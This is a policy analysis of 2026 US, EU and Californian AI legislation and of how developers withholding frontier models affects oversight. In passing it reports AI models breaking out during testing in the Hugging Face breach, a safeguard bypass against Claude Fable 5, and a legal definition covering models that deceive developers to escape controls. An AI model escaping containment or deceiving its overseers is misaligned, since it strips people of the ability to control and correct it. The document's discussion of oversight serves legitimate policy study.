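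The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act was probably a response to the Commerce Department forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. That happened eight days after the June draft came out, and Bullock's list of the draft's most important catastrophic-risk provisions includes no power to suspend a model. The July bill would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. An order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify it. Those provisions address the main complaints about what happened to Anthropic. In September, Trahan called existing federal governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

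The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) justifies the bill by citing both the Hugging Face breach and the June episode, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The bill came two days after OpenAI's disclosure. That is a short time to draft a bill with graduated powers and find a co-sponsor from the other party, so Lieu and Moran had probably begun earlier.

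The bill's text also fits the breach badly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, while the breach involved an unreleased model and began inside a test. A bill drafted on 21 July to prevent another Hugging Face breach would presumably have covered both unreleased models and tests. The bill's powers fit the June episode better, since Lieu complained that the government then had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown. But the bill might not have covered Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days and had no revenue from the previous year, unless officials counted it together with earlier Claude models.

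Gottheimer and Lawler sponsored two AI bills, announced nine days apart, and the second is much stricter. They cited the breach when they announced the first, the Stop Rogue AI Act, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That bill asks the federal standards institute to develop ways to find, track and control AI agents. The second, the American AI Security Act, resembles the June executive order, with the NSA in a leading role and a 30-day period before release, but makes participation compulsory. Gottheimer argued that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight.

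If Gottheimer did borrow from the order, Mythos plausibly led to his proposal for mandatory review. Anthropic's announcement alarmed the Treasury, the White House created a voluntary scheme, and Gottheimer, who thought it too weak, proposed to make it binding. The breach may still have persuaded him to act when he did. He announced the bill within two months of OpenAI's disclosure and six days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, so the date alone doesn't show how much each influenced him.

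The Senate draft is the least useful evidence of what moved legislators. Cruz wrote that the negotiators were working on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, which had little to do with Mythos's published cyber results or the breach. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. Before the August recess, Cruz had cancelled a committee session at which members would have amended and voted on the bill, so that he could concentrate on child safety. Even if the breach made the Senate more willing to act, it did not immediately make frontier AI Cruz's first priority.

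### The November election

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They also report that in an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidates. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), probably describing the same poll, puts the figure at 56% and gives the wording as a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

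That wording combines two different concerns. A voter angry about a data centre's noise and electricity use could give the same answer as one worried about rogue agents, and so could a voter who wanted more data centres. Voters also weren't asked whether AI mattered more than prices or health care. On the same day, voters passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, so many of the 56% may have been thinking about data centres rather than AI models. Six days later, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with data centres' energy costs, while the frontier safety bills did not advance.

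On model safety, an even larger majority, 86% of voters, supported requiring developers to be able to shut down their systems, according to a poll cited by Lieu's office from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. The office was already citing the poll two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, so much of this support probably existed beforehand. But few people oppose an off switch when they aren't told of any drawbacks, and despite this support the bill had not left committee by late November.

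The sponsors had announced all of these proposals by September, so voters didn't cause them by electing a new Congress. But legislators can read polls before an election, and may have wanted something to show voters in November. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the failed Utah bill, beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't stop him from winning, although many other issues also affect a primary.

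The election more visibly affected which bill might move next, and on what terms. In June, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted that a Democratic House would probably prefer its own party's framework to Trahan's deal with Obernolte. The article also described a letter in which 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to drop the plan to override state laws. Trahan rewrote that part of her bill 16 days after the election. By then, House Democrats had chosen Lieu for the fourth-highest post in their leadership, which may help his own bill in January.

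Democrats still lack the votes to override a presidential veto on their own. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. They also have to agree among themselves, and Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

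### The case against the bills

Opponents argue that strict rules would help China. Trump gave this reason when he cancelled the first signing of his executive order in May. Houchin, who supports the FRONTIER Act, has a narrower concern. She warns in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* that a patchwork of 50 state laws could let China get ahead. This is a reason for a single federal law, even one with audits.

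The risk from mandatory review depends on how long the review lasts. Suppose an American company is four months ahead of a foreign developer. A review that takes the full 60 days under the American AI Security Act would cut the company's lead in available products by about half, but not its lead in research, because it could keep training its next model while it waited. The loss would be serious if customers switched quickly to the foreign product and stayed with it, but much smaller if the review found a flaw that would otherwise have led to an emergency withdrawal like the one in June.

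Other critics emphasise cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also dates from November 2025, so it can't account for the cost of the audits or reviews in these bills. The concern about cost is better supported than the figure. By the group's count, states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, and complying with many different rules costs a small company proportionally more than a large one.

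Paul worried that a mandate might apply too widely. When he blocked Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. The objection has some force against a broadly worded law but much less against the House Kill Switch Act, which exempts any system that cost $100 million or less to train. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Kennedy replied to Paul that another study would only delay action.

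On 14 September, Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs is a partial answer, but it also gives people another reason to distrust the developers' warnings. The breach is better evidence of risk than any chief executive's statement, although it supports fears of much smaller harms than the end of the world.

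### Harm compared with restraint

The events of 2026 give some support to the common view that legislators act only after something has gone wrong, which would mean that a developer that withholds a model does little for regulation. WLRN reported that members had proposed bills "particularly after" the Hugging Face incident, and the sponsors of three House bills cited the incident. No sponsor is on record saying that Congress should act because Anthropic withheld a model. A new cross-party House caucus on AI safety, co-led by Moran, plans to examine incidents as they happen and inform Congress's response.

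People who think restraint matters more can reply that an incident rarely produces a law unless someone has a text, a co-sponsor and allies ready while the public is paying attention. US Senator Estes Kefauver, for example, had been pressing for stricter drug rules for more than two years when Americans read in July 1962 that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad. Less than three months later, a new law required companies to prove that their drugs work. Thalidomide's main problem was safety, not effectiveness, but the requirement was already part of Kefauver's plans, and the scandal gave him the votes to pass it.

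The FRONTIER Act resembles this case up to the point where Kefauver's bill passed. Its sponsors had a nearly finished bill when OpenAI disclosed the breach, and they used the news to promote it. An invented example shows how much such preparation could be worth. Suppose that a serious incident has a 50% chance of happening in a given year, and that the chance of a law depends on whether a bill is ready:

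| | Serious incident | No serious incident | Overall chance of a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill ready | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |
| No bill ready | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |

In this example, preparing a bill raises the overall chance of a law by 17 percentage points, 15 of which come from years with an incident. A law is about four times as likely when a bill is ready, but an observer could easily conclude that preparation hardly mattered, because almost every law would follow an incident.

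The reply is therefore sound in principle, but it holds only if restraint did the preparatory work, and in the 2026 case other people did most of it. California's legislators wrote the disclosure rules in 2025, and Obernolte had been working on a federal bill before April. Mythos led to Trahan's support and, indirectly, to the NSA's role in testing. The Commerce Department's June order gave sponsors a reason to write proper emergency procedures. Anthropic's original warning had made that order easier to justify, but the order's immediate cause was a report about a model the company had decided to sell.

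A stronger version of the claim that harm moves legislatures is also hard to support, because the breach had not led to a federal law four months later. It may have been too small. It also came shortly before Congress's August recess and a long election break, and the two chambers were still divided over state laws and over who should run the tests. Trahan evidently expected worse. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, she described the work as a race against the clock and said Congress had to act "before the next major incident".

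## How holding a model back can reduce oversight

Congress had passed none of the federal AI safety bills by the start of December 2026, and developers' restraint may be one reason. People who believe that companies already hold back dangerous models have less reason to push for a law requiring it. Withholding a model can also keep it outside existing laws, because many legal duties begin only when a company brings a product to market.

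### When a law is not worth the campaign

Economists have studied forestalling mostly in environmental policy. The public has to organise, raise money and lobby to get a law passed, and *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how companies can take advantage of that cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that an industry does harm worth 10, a law would cut the harm to 2, and campaigning for the law would cost the public 5.

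| What happens | Harm | Cost of the campaign | Total cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The public campaigns and gets the law | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Companies cut the harm voluntarily and there is no law | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose companies cause harm of 10, a law would reduce it to 2, and campaigning for the law costs the public 5. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns, because its total loss is then 7 instead of 10. If companies first cut the harm to 6, the law would remove only another 4, which is less than the campaign costs, so the public doesn't campaign. The harm is then three times what it would have been under the law, but the public's total loss is 6 instead of 7, so it is better off by this measure.

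The companies gain more. If removing each unit of harm costs them 1, the law would have cost them 8, and their voluntary effort costs 4. They could have done even less, since getting harm below 7 is enough to stop the campaign.

The public's total does not show who bears the harm. If attackers use an AI model to shut down a hospital, the patients are harmed, while the people who saved money by not campaigning may live somewhere else. The public also pays for a campaign only once, while the resulting law keeps reducing harm. If the harm figures are yearly, the public's total over two years is 9 with the law (5 for the campaign and 2 for each year's harm) and 12 with the voluntary arrangement. To forestall a law that people expect to last two years, the companies would have to cut the yearly harm below 4.5.

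A serious incident can greatly lower the cost of campaigning, because people are already angry and paying attention. If the cost of a campaign fell from 5 to 1, the companies would have to cut the harm below 3. If it rose above 8, nobody would campaign even against a harm of 10, and the companies could do nothing. If the model is right, companies will restrain themselves when they see a real threat of law. Maxwell and colleagues tested this with American data on toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat. Where membership grew, companies reduced their releases. The groups' members may also have pressured factories directly, so fear of a law may not explain the whole reduction.

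### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether people lose interest in a law once companies have acted. In experiments on voters, political activists and government officials, relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The result for activists is the most surprising, because they were recruited with the help of Audubon, a bird conservation organisation, and presumably cared about the environment more than most people do.

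The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined the programme. This may be because one company's restraint leaves most of the harm in place. In the invented example, if five companies each cause a fifth of the total harm of 10 and one stops completely, the other four still cause harm of 8. A law that brings the public's total cost down to 7 is therefore still worth a campaign.

By this reasoning, one cautious AI developer should not prevent much oversight. But for a few weeks in April 2026, Anthropic seemed to be the only company with a model like Claude Mythos Preview, so holding it back appeared to remove most of the danger. As one would expect from the experiments, David Sacks argued that companies' restraint made government approvals unnecessary. Trump still signed the June executive order, but review under it is only voluntary.

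This argument applies even though Anthropic later asked for a binding law, because a voter or official who thinks the problem is under control will lose interest in a law whatever the company intended.

The experiments may still be a poor guide to frontier AI. Most people already know that factories pollute, but few had heard of the danger that Anthropic announced. Suppose the public first puts the harm from AI models at 4 and the total burden of a law at 7, so nobody campaigns for one. Then a developer announces that the danger is really 12 and that its own restraint has cut it to 8. A law is now worth campaigning for, despite the restraint. Restraint prevents a law only if it reassures people more than the accompanying warning frightens them, and in 2026 the warning seems to have had the larger effect.

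### Police use of facial recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three technology companies stopped offering facial recognition to American police within four days of one another. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress on 8 June that the company no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software. On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its Rekognition service and said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. The next day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law governing the technology.

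Congress did not pass a law on facial recognition. Democratic members introduced a bill on 25 June 2020 to stop federal agencies using the technology, and reintroduced versions of it in 2021 and 2023. Amazon extended its pause on police use of its facial recognition software indefinitely in 2021.

There is little sign that Congress was about to act before the companies did, so the pauses probably didn't forestall a federal law. City and state governments had been restricting facial recognition since San Francisco's ban in 2019, and they continued to do so after the pauses. Boston's city council voted for a ban two weeks after Microsoft's announcement, and Portland, Oregon, and the state of Vermont followed that autumn. If the pauses had reassured people, these governments should have been less eager to legislate.

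The pauses were also far from industry-wide. Clearview AI and established suppliers such as the Japanese company NEC kept selling to police, and Microsoft said it had not been selling the technology to American police departments anyway. Anyone following the subject could see that police still had plenty of suppliers, so the experiments suggest the pauses would have had only a weak effect on demand for a law.

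Civil liberties groups, which had campaigned against Rekognition since 2018, also kept asking for bans after the pauses, as a later model of self-regulation would predict. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) examines a company that faces both a boycott and a possible regulator. Without a regulator, activists use the boycott to make the company restrain itself. With one, the company restrains itself to keep the regulator from acting, and activists continue the boycott to make regulation more likely. A voluntary concession is less likely to prevent a law if the campaigners who won it want the law more than the concession.

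The episode is better evidence that voluntary action can fail to lead to a law. Amazon and Microsoft both asked Congress for rules and gave it time to act. Six years later, police in most of the United States could still buy the technology from other companies.

### The White House accord

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a safety agreement on 29 September 2026, a day after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) calls the agreement the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Some news reports use only the subtitle. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI.

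The accord is one page long. According to the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company promises four things:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop the models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems.
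3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

None of these promises requires a company to hold back a model that fails an audit. The auditor reports to the board, and the accord gives the public and the government no right to see the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is a shared norm, a weaker form of oversight than even the voluntary review in the June order, because no government body tests anything.

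The White House probably wanted the accord to take the place of a law. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that the signing came as calls for tighter guardrails were growing. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes Trump as saying he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Mike Johnson, who as Speaker had great influence over which bills the House voted on, was also at the meeting.

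The companies left room for a law in the accord, which says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord stops short of supporting legislation now. This was a much weaker position for Amodei than the one he took in June, when he wanted the government to be able to block releases.

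OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra is very unlikely to have caused the accord, since a White House meeting of six technology leaders takes more than a day to arrange. The two were more likely separate responses to the same summer of incidents and warnings. Still, the news made Trump's claim about self-policing more believable on the day he made it, because a company had just given up a launch without any law requiring it to.

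Earlier economists had treated agreements between government and industry as a cheap substitute for regulation that would otherwise have followed. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) presents a model in which these agreements can instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already made stronger measures impossible. In that case the agreement doesn't prevent a law, because none would have passed.

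Lyon's explanation fits the president better. His administration had repeatedly rejected calls for broad federal legislation before the accord, so the likely alternative to a voluntary promise was no promise. The accord might more plausibly forestall legislation in Congress, where members of both parties had already proposed binding rules.

The accord had not reduced oversight by early December. Six weeks after it was signed, Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill to require review by the National Security Agency, and Trahan's rewritten bill was stricter than her original. Lau and colleagues say incoming Democratic committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies. They expect that states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats had won full control of six more states. According to Crowell & Moring, California had also enacted laws that set up a way to validate AI auditors,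 though its legislators had presumably voted on them before the accord.

The experience of 2023 suggests the same. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies that July, and three months later he signed his binding order on test results. But both his order and the 2026 election had their own causes, and nobody can say how much stronger the demand for a law would have been without the promises. The accord could still matter in 2027 if it gives Trump a respectable reason to veto a bill.

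Whether the accord reassures anyone may depend on what the companies do next. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates set when officials met the companies on 3 December. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they were to have minimum standards for their internal controls and would "aim" to have the board committee meet. The auditors could therefore be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check.

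A public promise can also create some legal risk for a company that breaks it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and Baker Botts reports that the agency was already investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC could easily pursue a developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned. The accord might also make it easier to pass a law requiring audits, because if six companies hire auditors in three months, they will find it hard to tell Congress that compulsory audits are impractical.

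### What counts as placing a model on the EU market

Withholding a model can also help a developer avoid oversight without persuading anyone that a law is unnecessary. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, so whether it covers a withheld model depends on what counts as placing it on the market. The Act defines this as first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

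This definition does not require the model to be available to the general public. A restricted release to a single European bank could count, even if the developer gave the bank free credits. Several partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing have large operations in Europe, so Anthropic may have placed Mythos Preview on the EU market in April if it let them use the model there.

Anthropic could have replied that this was a trial, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exemption fits a company that evaluates a new model for its developer, but it fits Glasswing less well because the partners were mainly using Mythos to look for flaws in their own software and were due to pay for it once their credits ran out. No court had ruled on whether the exemption covered this kind of use.

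Some of the Act's duties start before a release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing a training threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, so they often know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks from developing the model, as well as from its sale and use.

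But these early duties probably apply only to a developer that intends to put the model on the EU market. If an American company trained a model, decided it was too dangerous to sell and used it only in California, the company could argue that the Act never applied to that model. If it had first planned a European launch, it might have had to notify the Commission during training and then been freed from the remaining duties when it cancelled the launch.

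The Act's introductory text narrows this gap. It exempts a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses a withheld model to run a service for European customers would therefore have trouble claiming the exemption. The exemption is harder to judge when a company uses the withheld model to write software or produce training data for another model that it sells in Europe. The withheld model may have contributed a great deal to that product, but the company could probably have made it without the withheld model, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the withheld model was essential.

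Regulators need to know what a model can do to decide whether their rules apply to it. Anthropic reportedly left European regulators out when it first shared Mythos Preview. Had the model been on general sale, European Commission staff could have bought access. From August 2026, the Commission is due to have powers to demand documents and evaluate models, but it would still have to show that the EU AI Act covered the model.

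### California's rules on internal use

California's SB 53, the disclosure law in force since January 2026, deals with unreleased models more directly. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

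By contrast, a developer must publish a report on a particular model only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Restricted releases count, unless the third party gets the model mainly to help develop or evaluate it. So a company in Anthropic's position in April would have had to publish a report on Mythos Preview, and Anthropic did publish a long system card. OpenAI would not have to publish such a report on GPT-6.1 Astra if it never let an outsider use the model, but any risk it found in using Astra internally should appear in the summaries.

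The summaries provide only limited oversight. The law exempts them from public records requests, and state officials don't have to examine the model. Each developer writes its own assessment under its own framework, so a careless one can send a reassuring summary. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with revenue in the billions.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The definition covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer that withholds a model is most likely to see this deception in internal tests, so some of the most important evidence may never reach the state. Legislators had a sensible reason for the exception, since without it a developer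 that tested its models thoroughly would have to file reports constantly.

### The pending federal bills

The bills before Congress differ as much in scope as in strictness. The table compares them with the European and Californian laws, and some entries are inferences from what triggers each bill's duties.

| Law or bill | What starts the main duties | A model supplied only to chosen partners | A model used only inside the company |
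|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing the model on the EU market, with notification possible earlier | Covered if the partners get it for use in the EU in a commercial activity | Mostly not covered, unless it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights |
| SB 53 | Training for the safety framework; supply to others for the report on the model | Covered | Covered by the framework and the summaries, but needs no public report |
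| FRONTIER Act | Training above a threshold | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Offering the system to others | Probably covered | Not covered |
| American AI Security Act | Release | Depends on what counts as a release | Not covered |

The American AI Security Act would require its strictest check before a general release but no check on a model that stays inside the company. If it had been law in September, OpenAI could have withheld Astra from release and kept using it internally without sending it to the NSA.

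Even with such a gap, a company may do better by releasing a model and accepting review than by withholding it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model would earn $100 million on general sale and that compulsory review would cost the developer $40 million in delays and staff time. Releasing the model would still earn the developer $60 million, on top of the benefit of internal use, which it would get either way. But if it could earn $70 million by supplying only a few large customers, and this did not count as a release, it would make more by avoiding review. Legislators who worry about deliberate avoidance should therefore focus on restricted releases. The gap for internal use matters mainly for models that a company has already withheld for some other reason, which are likely to include the most dangerous ones.

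### Models that stay inside the company

Mills reported that, by November, people at both Anthropic and OpenAI were considering whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. A model kept inside the company is harder for criminals to misuse than one on sale, but it can still damage the company's own systems or escape from them, and foreign agents can try to steal it. It can also help the company build its next models faster than outsiders realise.

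Withholding a model also removes informal scrutiny. When a model is on sale, academics, journalists and competitors look for its faults. Amazon's researchers, for example, found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. Outsiders can examine a withheld model only with the developer's permission.

Britain's experience suggests that a developer's permission to test its models is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview before its launch, but reportedly did not test a later model, Mythos 5.1, before Anthropic released it. This happened because British law gave the institute no right to test either model, not because of withholding, since Anthropic did release the newer one. A government that relies on a developer's goodwill can lose access from one model to the next, and if a model is fully withheld, the government may not learn that it has missed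 anything.

### Rules that start before release

Legislators could close most of these gaps by choosing an earlier trigger. A rule tied to training would apply once a developer used more than a set amount of computing power. The developer could predict when it would cross that threshold and couldn't avoid the rule by cancelling a launch. Anthropic's June proposal, which includes risk reports on internal models, comes close to such a rule. A rule tied to internal deployment would require an evaluation before employees began to use a model widely.

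In 2026, a rule tied to internal deployment would have brought in evaluators when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, six weeks before the announcement. It might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that year, because OpenAI's models were still being tested when they broke out. Only a rule that covered training and testing would have applied to them, for example by requiring a secure test environment for any model able to attack other systems.

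Many developers would object that these rules regulate research. Companies train a lot of experimental models that never become products, and a full audit of each would waste the time of the few people qualified to do it. A computing threshold is also a crude measure of danger, and gets cruder as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. Legislators can answer much of this objection by increasing the duties in stages. A developer might have to notify the government when a large training run begins, test the model for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, and undergo a full independent review only before supplying it to anyone else.

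Some people support lighter rules for withheld models because a law that treats a cautious developer like one that sells to everyone doesn't reward caution. This is a fair argument about misuse by customers, which withholding prevents. It is much weaker for theft, or for a model that evades its developer's controls, because both can happen without a public launch. For withheld models, a law could drop the tests that concern customers and keep the rest.

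Enforcement is the more serious difficulty. A product launch is public, but outsiders can't see how many employees use an internal model or what they let it do. Officials would need access to the company's records and employees willing to report violations. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators, who could also check whether a supposedly experimental model had become part of daily work, if the companies gave them the right to tell a regulator.

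On paper, the White House accord has a wider reach than most of these laws, because its first promise covers models during training as well as deployment, whether or not they are sold. Its signatories suggested that Congress might turn the accord into law. If it does, Congress could keep that scope and add what the accord lacks, such as a regulator that sees the auditors' reports and penalties for companies that ignore them.
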